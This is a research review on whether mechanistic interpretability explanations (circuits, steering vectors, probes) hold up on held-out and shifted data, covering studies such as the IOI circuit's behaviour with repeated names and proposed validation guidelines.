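Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer in three ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps only the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Clustering replaces each vector with the nearest of a limited number of typical ones. They fitted both methods to 1,000 training sentences. The third, one-hot attention, uses no data. It makes the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, whereas the original spreads its attention over several.

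Their in-distribution test used new sentences whose bracket structures had occurred in training. With the vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of these sentences. On new bracket structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably from it. Overfitting to the 1,000 sentences cannot explain this drop, because the in-distribution sentences were also new. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original's accuracy fell to about 75%, and an eight-dimensional simplified model did poorly at some depths that the original handled.

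Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. That can be enough for familiar sentences, which have few competing brackets, but the original model relied on finer distinctions to generalize.

One-hot attention matched the original network on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who trusted it would therefore overestimate the network's accuracy on deeper nesting, whereas SVD would lead them to expect failures on structures the network can handle.

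The researchers repeated the SVD experiment on larger models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They tested these models on more deeply nested Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often in the unfamiliar languages, but deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. The head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

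Friedman and colleagues expected that fitting the simplification to more varied data would help in some cases, but not when a feature that matters for behaviour accounts for little of the variation between vectors, because SVD still drops it. They compared the problem to research on the retina, where experimenters long used simple bars and grids. Experiments with natural scenes later found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which experiments with bars could not have found.

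### Averages that hide single prompts

A steering vector can work on average on held-out questions and still push many individual answers the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personality traits and attitudes. Each vector is the average activation at answers that show the trait minus the average at answers that do not. For each dataset, they extracted the vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining 50%.

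They added the vector to the activations of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the difference between the two answers' logits at each strength. Steerability is the slope of the line fitted to these points. A slope of 2 means increasing the strength by 1 raises the desired answer's logit by 2 relative to the other's, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

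The slope varied widely across held-out questions from the same dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions. Earlier work had missed this by reporting averages. For some traits, much of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or worded as Yes or No, even though the researchers had balanced these labels when extracting the vector. The vector had apparently captured features of the question format along with the trait.

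For the shifted test, Tan and colleagues inserted instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Their score was relative steerability:

s_rel = s(v_A, D_B) ÷ s(v_B, D_B).

v_A is the vector from the original prompts, v_B is a vector extracted from the changed prompts, and both are applied to the changed prompts, D_B. Suppose v_A's slope falls from 1.0 on the original prompts to 0.6 on D_B. If v_B also reaches only 0.6, the ratio is 1, and the trait has become harder to steer. If v_B reaches 1.0, the ratio is 0.6, and v_A has failed to transfer to the changed prompts.

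Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the changed ones, but less well on average, especially for Qwen. For several traits, the vectors were brittle. They generalized better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This dependence limits their practical value, since people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show. The same traits were easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) started from these results and looked for the causes in the models' activations.

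An average score can also hide how much a circuit's performance varies between prompts, as Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit. If a circuit scores 1.5 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, its average is a perfect 1, and a thousand held-out prompts of the same kind would give the same average. Held-out data reveal this variation only if the researcher also reports the spread of scores.

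### Searching for the circuit again

Besides testing a fixed explanation on new data, researchers can repeat the search on new data and see whether they find the same explanation. Méloux and colleagues supplied a statistical framework for this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). A typical search scores each connection's importance on one prompt, averages the scores over the discovery prompts, and keeps the connections above a cut-off as the circuit. The average is an estimate of a connection's importance over all prompts of that kind. Another sample would give a slightly different estimate, and connections near the cut-off would enter or leave the circuit. Méloux and colleagues observed that researchers seldom report uncertainty about the circuits they find.

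*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits found by EAP-IG, a search method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection. Resampling prompts of the same kind tests for selection error, while paraphrasing tests for sensitivity to wording, so a circuit could be stable under one and not the other.

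Anani and colleagues proposed to keep only the stable components. Their method deletes each discovery example with probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the share of runs that select it is reliably above a threshold τ. They prove, at a confidence level of 99.9%, that the decision about a component then stays the same for any dataset within r edits of the original, where

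r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down,

and an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. For image classifiers they used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change of one photograph. Larger discovery sets supported values up to 59. Rewording every prompt counts as one edit per prompt, which soon exceeds the guarantee.

They also tested whether such circuits work on shifted data. The table shows accuracy in GPT-2 Small and, in brackets, the share of connections kept. In the greater-than task, the model completes a span of years with a later year.

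| Task | Full model, shifted prompts | Ordinary circuit, original prompts | Ordinary circuit, shifted prompts | Certified circuit, shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.98 | 1.00 (30%) | 0.99 (80%) | 1.00 (49%) |
| IOI-Hard | 0.79 | 1.00 (20%) | 0.85 (30%) | 0.91 (30%) |
| Greater-than | 1.00 | 1.00 (4%) | 1.00 (4%) | 1.00 (1%) |

Anani and colleagues chose the circuit size that gave the best accuracy on each test set. On shifted prompts, the best ordinary IOI circuit contained 80% of the network's connections, so its two scores, which seem almost equal, come from circuits of very different sizes. Choosing the size on the shifted prompts also reintroduces some selection error, which favours both kinds of circuit.

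In their image experiments on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often misclassify, the full network was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. A circuit that does so much better than its network is not reproducing the network's behaviour. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled everything a crocodile would have scored 100%. These scores show that a circuit can produce the right label, but not that it explains how the full network behaves.

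How similar two circuits appear also depends on which parts the researcher compares. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from networks that predict the next step of a short formal proof. The sets of attention heads in two networks' circuits overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. A finding that a circuit "changed" on new data is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies the unit of comparison.

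### Variants of the same task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a circuit on each variant of a task and then tested it on the other variants. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The variants differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. Each search used 600 prompts, and each test used 200 held-out ones. The models were GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although some could not do every task.

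Their faithfulness score has the same form as the earlier ratio, except that they subtracted the score of an empty circuit from both numerator and denominator, so a score of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one. They compared each imported circuit with one discovered on the target variant itself, and counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the sampling noise. As with relative steerability, the imported circuit is not penalized on a variant where no circuit does well.

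| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on held-out questions of that kind, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The search for the circuit had not used either set of prompts, so the drop is due to the change of position.

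For most pairs of variants, circuits transferred in only one direction. The circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs. In Llama, for example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but not the reverse. Or the two variants may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. The failed transfers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

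### The IOI circuit when both names repeat

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried to make the best-known circuit, IOI, fail. They summarized Wang and colleagues' account of it as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. If both names occur twice, nothing is left, so the circuit should fail. In one prompt, John and Mary go to the store, a short clause adds that Mary was happy, and John then gives somebody a drink. They also wrote prompts in which Mary occurs three times, and generated 200 prompts of each kind.

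GPT-2 Small still preferred the correct name on these prompts, though by a smaller margin. The original circuit's performance hardly dropped. The table gives average logit differences, with the circuit-to-model ratio in brackets.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | Not needed |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
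| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

The circuit did better than the full model, with a ratio as high as 2.59. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit. In the original prompts only John repeats, so Wang and colleagues' circuit feeds the heads that detect repetition from a single position, the second "John". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, which removes the interfering signal that Mary repeats too. The repetition-detecting heads then detect only John's repetition, the S-Inhibition Heads turn attention away from John, and the Name Mover Heads copy Mary.

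They named this effect "S2 Hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject. It does not occur in the full model, where one S-Inhibition Head attends about equally to the repeated John and the repeated Mary. In the isolated circuit, the same head attends more than twice as much to John as to Mary. The effect would not have shown up on the original prompts, because they had no second repeated name to erase.

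Nainani and colleagues then used Wang and colleagues' method to search for new circuits on the changed prompts. They found the same 26 heads and 110 connections. The only additions were 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. With these connections, the circuit's score fell below the full model's, as it had on the original prompts. The ratio of the two scores came much closer to 1 on the prompts with three Marys, but only slightly closer on those with two. Most heads also kept their earlier functions.

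This is good evidence that GPT-2 Small reuses the circuit. To find the added connections, the researchers started from the original circuit, which could have biased the result towards reuse, but they also measured the effects of all the other heads in the model and found none that needed adding. The new prompts differed only modestly from the originals, keeping the same situation and adding a short sentence or two, so we can't tell from this result whether the same heads handle a passage from a novel.

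### Components and accounts

A circuit paper usually claims both that certain components carry out a task and that they compute it in a particular way. The IOI result shows that the first claim can hold on new data even when the second fails. On the changed prompts, the same 26 heads still carried out the task, but the three-step algorithm that was supposed to describe them yielded no answer.

The new account does not fully explain how the model selects which name to suppress, now that the repetition heads flag both. Nainani and colleagues found that the model does better when Mary is mentioned first, and that one head, which normally attends to the preceding word, responds mostly to whichever name came first. They left the rest of the mechanism to future work.

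The two claims need different tests. To test the components, a researcher can ablate everything else on new prompts, or repeat the search on those prompts. To test the account, the researcher has to use it to predict what the full model will do on prompts where rival accounts make different predictions, and then run the model. A circuit's score cannot replace this second test. On the prompts with three Marys, the circuit produced the right name by a wide margin, although the account implied that it should not.

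Whether a circuit transfers can also depend on whether it is compared by its heads or by the connections between them, because the same heads can take part in every variant of a task while their connections differ. In GPT-2 Small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants that Rai and colleagues tested transferred both ways. This seems to contradict Nainani and colleagues, but Rai and colleagues' circuits are lists of connections, and Nainani and colleagues also had to add connections to bring their circuit closer to the model. The two studies also used different variants and search methods, so some disagreement may remain.

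A circuit can generalize across tasks without being a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama. Its faithfulness score was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found separately for the two tasks scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own prompts but failed on each other's, scoring 0.12 and −0.17. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had largely merged two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this.

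This weakens the case for adding variety to the discovery prompts. A more varied set may well produce a circuit that passes on every variant, but the circuit may combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the grouping largely separated the two variants. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four cases, compared with two under random grouping. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

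Sometimes an explanation fails to carry over because the network treats the inputs differently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2b adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. For all 64 combinations of lengths, he ranked the model's connections by importance and measured how well the rankings agreed. When the threshold for similarity was a correlation of 0.4, all combinations formed one group. At 0.6 they split into about five groups, with sums whose first number was longer separated from sums whose second number was longer. Swapping the lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Since the order of the numbers makes no difference to a sum, a model with a general method for addition should treat both orders alike. A circuit that failed to transfer between them would be evidence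 that the model lacks such a method, although Sun's comparison is correlational.

### Why these experiments give no failure rate

A small experiment can show that an explanation fails on new data, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. Estimating how often explanations fail requires representative samples of both explanations and the changes in data they are likely to be tested against in use. These studies had neither, since Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts specifically to defeat the IOI algorithm, and Friedman and colleagues chose tasks that allowed difficult tests of generalization.

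The apparent failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of task. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, 18 of 21 IOI pairs failed in at least one direction, but none of the nine sequence-completion pairs did. The overall count of 93 failures in 136 pairs mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs, and many of those pairs share a variant. Tan and colleagues came closer to a representative sample because they drew many of their 40 datasets at random from a larger collection, but they tested only one way of making steering vectors, in two models, on multiple-choice questions.

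Published studies may also overrepresent failures, since a failed explanation is more surprising than one that passes a routine check. To get a usable estimate of how often explanations fail on new data, researchers would need to pick published explanations at random, set the new data and the passing score in advance, and report every result.

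## What research agendas and guidelines have asked for since 2024

Up to 2023, critics of interpretability research had asked for falsifiable claims and useful tools, but not for tests on held-out data. Since then, mechanistic interpretability researchers have written agendas and guidelines for their own field, and have gradually begun to ask explicitly for tests on new data. According to Lan and colleagues, a 2024 review of the field by Bereska and Gavves stressed well-defined metrics, standardized benchmarks and algorithmic testbeds. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues asked for out-of-distribution tests of probes, though not of circuits. In 2026, Lan and colleagues extended the request to circuits and steering vectors.

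### Probes and circuits in *Open Problems*

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that conflating hypotheses with conclusions had "regrettably been commonplace", the same complaint Räuker and colleagues made in 2022. The paper's 29 authors include both Casper, whose posts had criticized the field, and researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities who develop its methods. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, combined their views, and a later version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025.

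Sharkey and colleagues suggest validating a hypothesis by checking whether it makes good predictions about the network. Researchers can predict how strongly a component will activate on different inputs, or how an ablation will change the rest of the network. They can also predict unusual failures, or use the explanation to write an adversarial example by hand. They can build a replacement part from the explanation and put it into the network, as Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did for neurons that detect curves. They can test their method on a network whose mechanism they already know. Finally, they can use the explanation for an engineering goal and, to meet the highest standard, compare the result with methods that do not rely on interpretability.

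Some of these tests don't need new data. An adversarial example is always a new input, but a replacement part could work on the data used to form the hypothesis and fail on other data. For predicted activations, Sharkey and colleagues mention "different inputs" but do not specify that the researcher should not have used them to form the hypothesis.

Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to evaluate probes on out-of-distribution data that vary "along task-specific dimensions", because a network's activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily find a direction that matches its training labels for the wrong reason. For example, a probe trained on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts might seem to detect which name occurs twice. But in those prompts the repeated name always belongs to the person who gives the drink, so the probe might detect the giver instead. Testing the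 probe on sentences in which the repeated name belongs to the receiver would distinguish the two.

They describe a final step of validating a circuit by its faithfulness, minimality (it contains no unnecessary components) and completeness (no component outside it matters for the task). In discussing circuits, they do not ask researchers to measure any of these on held-out or shifted prompts.

However, all three depend on the prompts. For example, testing completeness on the original IOI prompts could not have revealed the connections that Nainani and colleagues later had to add for prompts with a second or third "Mary".

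The different treatment of probes and circuits probably reflects where the methods came from. A probe is a trained classifier, and people who train classifiers routinely worry about overfitting. Researchers usually find a circuit by searching through thousands of connections, which can also overfit by selecting some that matter only on the prompts used in the search.

Sharkey and colleagues set a higher standard. They say a researcher understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal. They add that the range of inputs a researcher needs to analyse depends on the purpose. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour may require only a narrow range, while a mathematical proof that a system is safe may require all of it. This suggests taking shifted data from the situations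 in which someone intends to rely on the explanation.

### Carrying a claim over to other models

Trott asks what would justify extending a claim from one model to another. A researcher who wants only to describe GPT-2 Small does not need to answer this question, but Trott argues that most interpretability researchers hope to find mechanisms that many models share.

He proposes that researchers specify in what respect they expect a mechanism to carry over. He lists its function, its position, when it develops in training, its relations to other components, and its geometric configuration, such as the region of parameter space it occupies. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, meet several of these criteria. They perform the same function in models of various sizes, emerge at similar points in training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and work together with a head that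 attends to the previous token.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same. His experiment did not test for shared function, because he measured where heads attend and not what they contribute to the output. The results support his claim that an attention pattern can develop at a predictable time, but they do not yet show that the heads have the same function in each model.

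He mentions new prompts only in a footnote to his proposal, as a further complication. He did compare the heads' behaviour across the ten stories he used as input, and found it remarkably consistent. His comparison between a sample and a population also applies to prompts. A researcher who tests 15 templates has taken a sample of sentences and should be able to say what larger set it represents.

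Trott considers the objection that automated methods make generalization less important, since researchers could search for the circuit again in every new model. He replies that they would still need a theory to describe how the resulting circuits resemble each other. A more practical reply applies to generalization across prompts, because a developer can repeat the search in each model before releasing it, but not for every kind of input that users will later send.

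Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, sets out a procedure for testing claims on new models. The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it blind on held-out models. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls, and test whether the claim generalizes out of distribution. Without registration, a researcher could adjust the claim to fit the results after seeing them, and the data would no longer be held out in any useful sense.

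### Guidelines that name new data

Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that each was partly right, but that their different methods had made them impossible to compare. To help readers judge such claims, Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would review studies continuously and develop shared guidelines. They offer their own guidelines as examples for discussion.

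Several of these agendas and guidelines recommend testing on new data. Their recommendations include testing explanations on counterfactual inputs and "hold-out distributions" to avoid interpretability illusions, using several prompt distributions for activation patching and recording how the results vary, and evaluating steering vectors on diverse benchmarks. Lan and colleagues also recommend using several templates, datasets and random seeds, because Nainani and colleagues had shown that a circuit's behaviour can change with the prompt format.

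In an appendix, they apply the request directly to circuits and want every confirmed claim to pass tests of three properties on out-of-distribution examples of the capability. The circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, changes inside it should have effects that changes outside it do not, and it should contain no unnecessary components. This requirement would fill the gap that Sharkey and colleagues left.

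The phrase "hold-out distributions" is ambiguous, however, because it could mean either held-out data or shifted data. A researcher who tests a circuit on 1,000 new prompts from the original templates might think they have followed the guideline. Elsewhere, Lan and colleagues ask more clearly for stress tests on both data from the same distribution and shifted data.

Lee and colleagues explain why shifted data can be necessary even to say what a component represents. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. The English sentence does not specify a gender, so the translation is valid, but the model may have inferred the gender from the profession. Suppose a neuron causes the masculine form, and in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and sentences that follow the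 same pattern can't show which. A sentence about a male nurse could, because the neuron should activate if it represents "male" but not if it represents "doctor". The neuron's role in choosing the masculine form suggests possible bias only if it represents "doctor", in which case a developer may want to change how the model uses it.

They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that SAEs, attention maps, probes and concept bottleneck models (which make predictions from concepts that experts have labelled) each fail at least one of these standards. They rate only probing as clearly reproducible, which is surprising given that Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes risk picking up spurious correlations.

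Lee and colleagues also use "reproducible" in two ways. In one place they require an interpretation to hold out of distribution to count as reproducible, but in another they count both readings of the neuron as reproducible, although the two lead to different predictions out of distribution. Treating agreement between repeated runs and success on shifted data as separate requirements would be clearer, because a method can produce the same wrong explanation every time.

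### Stating the scope of a claim

Mechanistic Validity, a set of criteria published on a website in 2026, uses five types of validity to evaluate a mechanism. One of them, external validity, concerns whether a claim also holds for other prompts, models and intervention strengths. Mechanistic Validity compares this to pharmacology, where researchers study how a drug's effect varies with the dose and between populations.

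Of these proposals, Mechanistic Validity asks most directly for new prompts. Its *Criterion E5 — Robustness* names testing only on the discovery templates as the common failure, and asks for comparable faithfulness on a distribution of prompts that the researcher did not use to find the circuit. To pass, a claim must hold up under paraphrased prompts, a change of model size and a held-out task. The minimum for reporting is only one of these three kinds of test, so an author could meet it by testing a larger model on the same templates.

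Mechanistic Validity has a separate criterion for what the author writes, *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty*, which requires a scope statement with every verdict on a claim. The statement has four parts, shown here with the framework's own example, a study of how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers |
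| Task and prompts | Subject-verb agreement, on the held-out part of a dataset by Linzen and colleagues (2016) |
| Evidence | 200 prompts and three random seeds; zero ablation at one point in the network |
| Not tested | Other models (GPT-2 Medium, Pythia), other families of prompts, and whether the effect is specific to this task |

This example shows that the study used held-out data but no shifted prompts. Without the last row, a reader might mistake a result about one dataset for a general account of how GPT-2 Small handles agreement. Mechanistic Validity warns of a similar problem with IOI, where a finding on 15 templates can turn into a claim about "the IOI mechanism".

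The scope statement requires no new experiments. Like the rule that Räuker and colleagues proposed, it lets an author either test a broader claim or make a narrower one. That makes it easy to adopt, but an author could list the same untested conditions in every paper and never test them.

### What each proposal would require

The proposals differ in what they mean by new data, and two of them focus on new models more than new prompts.

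| Proposal | What an author would have to do | New data required |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | Treat descriptions as hypotheses and test their predictions; report faithfulness, minimality and completeness for circuits | Shifted data for probes |
| Trott | Say which models a claim covers and in what respect their mechanisms should match | Other models |
| Bugaud | Register a prediction, test it blind, then intervene with controls | Held-out models, followed by an out-of-distribution test |
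| Lan and colleagues | Follow shared guidelines, preregister tests and provide what an auditor needs to repeat them | Held-out and shifted data, with several templates, datasets and seeds |
| Lee and colleagues | Make claims that could fail, that hold up when repeated, and that predict behaviour | Shifted inputs on which rival explanations disagree |
| Mechanistic Validity | State the scope of the claim and what remains untested | At least one of new prompts, another model size or another task |

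Bugaud makes registration a required step, and Lan and colleagues recommend preregistered tests. Without preregistration, an author could try a circuit on five shifted datasets and report only the two on which it worked. Lan and colleagues also ask authors to report negative cases, but a reader could not easily tell whether an author had left some out.

### Whether checklists give a false sense of rigour

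Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a study can pass a list of tests and still be wrong, and that readers may trust it too much because it passed. They want guidelines to count as one dimension among many in judging a study, and they stress that passing an audit does not make a result robust.

In their hypothetical example, a study claims to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognize signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. Auditors repeat the main experiments on held-out data with fresh random seeds and find effects of similar size. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the logits of "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or even a negative one. The held-out test confirmed that the measurement was repeatable but did not reveal that the study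 had measured the wrong quantity.

Lan and colleagues also built a simple auditing tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit passed eight, including one labelled "Robustness (held-out / shifts)", and failed the two on random seeds and ties between components during the search. A pass on robustness could mean that the author tested either new prompts from the same templates or an entirely different kind of text. The tool also checks only what the author wrote, so a confident description of a weak test might pass.

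Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* avoid part of this problem by rejecting any overall score. A circuit with strong causal evidence from one set of prompts and a circuit with moderate evidence from two families of models could receive the same total, although they support different claims. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit rates the causal evidence as "causally suggestive" and external validity as "Weak". Averaging the two would hide that the main weakness is in generalization.

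Numerical thresholds raise a similar difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes evaluating methods by faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, but concedes that the cut-off for success may have no theoretical basis and that results can depend on the task. With a cut-off of 0.80, for example, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.81 on shifted prompts would pass and one with 0.79 would fail, although the first is hardly better.

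Others may object that the field is too young for standards, or that its methods change too quickly. Lan and colleagues answer that a growing field becomes harder to organize the longer it waits, and that general approaches such as activation patching and steering will outlast particular techniques. They propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise. Their answer is reasonable on timing, but it doesn't remove the danger of false rigour. A scope statement addresses that danger better than a ticked box, because readers can see which data the author used and judge whether they were enough.

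### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that a good validation score does not establish that the proposed mechanism causes the behaviour. To draw that conclusion, they argue, a researcher also needs identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports one causal explanation over its rivals. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect have to state such assumptions so that others can challenge them.

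Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: that the circuit includes every causal pathway for the behaviour, that replacing an activation does not switch on a normally dormant parallel pathway, and that the metric, such as the logit difference, captures the behaviour of interest. Patching can have a large effect even if any one of these is false. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the features are the ones the model uses and that they do not break down into simpler features. Steering with a feature can show that it affects the output without showing that either assumption holds.

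They illustrate the problem with work by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who patched a direction in a model's activations that seemed to carry a known feature and obtained the expected change in behaviour. Activating a perpendicular direction in the same small subspace produced the same change, so the effect, though real, did not show that the first direction was responsible.

Lin and Liu would require authors to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, how they support it. The main text would list the assumptions and the evidence for each. Authors would have to test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. They would also have to discuss what remains of the conclusions if key assumptions fail. In their audit of published papers, Lin and Liu found none with a section devoted to such assumptions.

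Their application to the IOI circuit is partly unfair. They fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, although they acknowledge that it was raised a year later. Wang and colleagues had also found such a pathway themselves, the heads that take over when the main Name Mover Heads fail. They had tested an important assumption without presenting it as one, which a numbered list would have made easier to see.

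Lin and Liu's argument applies to scores on any data, including held-out and shifted data, which they do not discuss. For example, the original IOI circuit scored well on the prompts with three Marys only because ablation had removed the signal that Mary repeats. A researcher who saw only that score might have concluded that the explanation had passed a test on shifted data.

Shifted data can still help with identification. In the translation example from Lee and colleagues, a sentence about a male nurse separates two explanations that agree on every sentence in the training data. This works when the rival explanations predict different activations or outputs on some input the researcher can find. If two pathways inside a network always carry the same information, no prompt will show which one the model relies on, and the researcher has to intervene on each separately.

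*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects the two problems in a pilot study of how papers word their claims. It places each claim and the method behind it on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks evidence of association lowest, evidence from interventions next, and claims about what would have happened otherwise highest. For example, a probe alone cannot support the claim that a model "uses" a concept, no matter how much data it is tested on or what kind.

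Lin and Liu's requirements have the opposite gap, because none of their three assumptions for activation patching concerns the prompts. An author could defend all three on sentences built from 15 templates, correctly identify the cause of the behaviour there, and still be wrong about how the model completes a sentence from a novel.

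## How published studies chose their test data

Researchers who train probes took over the habit of holding out some examples for testing from people who train classifiers. That habit did not include testing on shifted data, which became central to work on truth probes in 2023, after critics found that earlier probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Early circuit researchers searched for a circuit and scored it on prompts from the same templates, and only later began to use separate prompts for searching and scoring.

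### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adverb. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated for grammar and traditionally divided into training, development and test sets. Hewitt and Liang trained on about 40,000 sentences and reported accuracy on the development set. They also used the development set to decide when to stop training, so the scores are not strictly held-out, though the bias from so few decisions is probably small.

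High accuracy on these sentences did not prove that ELMo encodes parts of speech. New sentences consist mostly of familiar words, and a probe that can identify a word can memorize its usual tag. To measure how much a probe could achieve this way, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary has a fixed random tag. If "drink" got the adverb tag, every "drink" in the training and development sentences counted as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help on this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

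| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on real tags are almost identical, but the large network could memorize nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Which of ELMo's layers scored higher also depended on the measure. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

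Hewitt and Liang noted that researchers usually try to shrink the gap between training and test accuracy, and found that this was not enough to make a probe selective. A probe can memorize the tags of words that recur in the test sentences, much as the same templates recur in held-out prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). Shifting the test data to words absent from the training sentences would address this problem, because a memorized list of tags does not help with a new word.

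The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context, but describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. The control works because each word keeps its random label from one sentence to the next. If every occurrence of a word got a new random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and the control would subtract about the same amount from every score.

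*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states.

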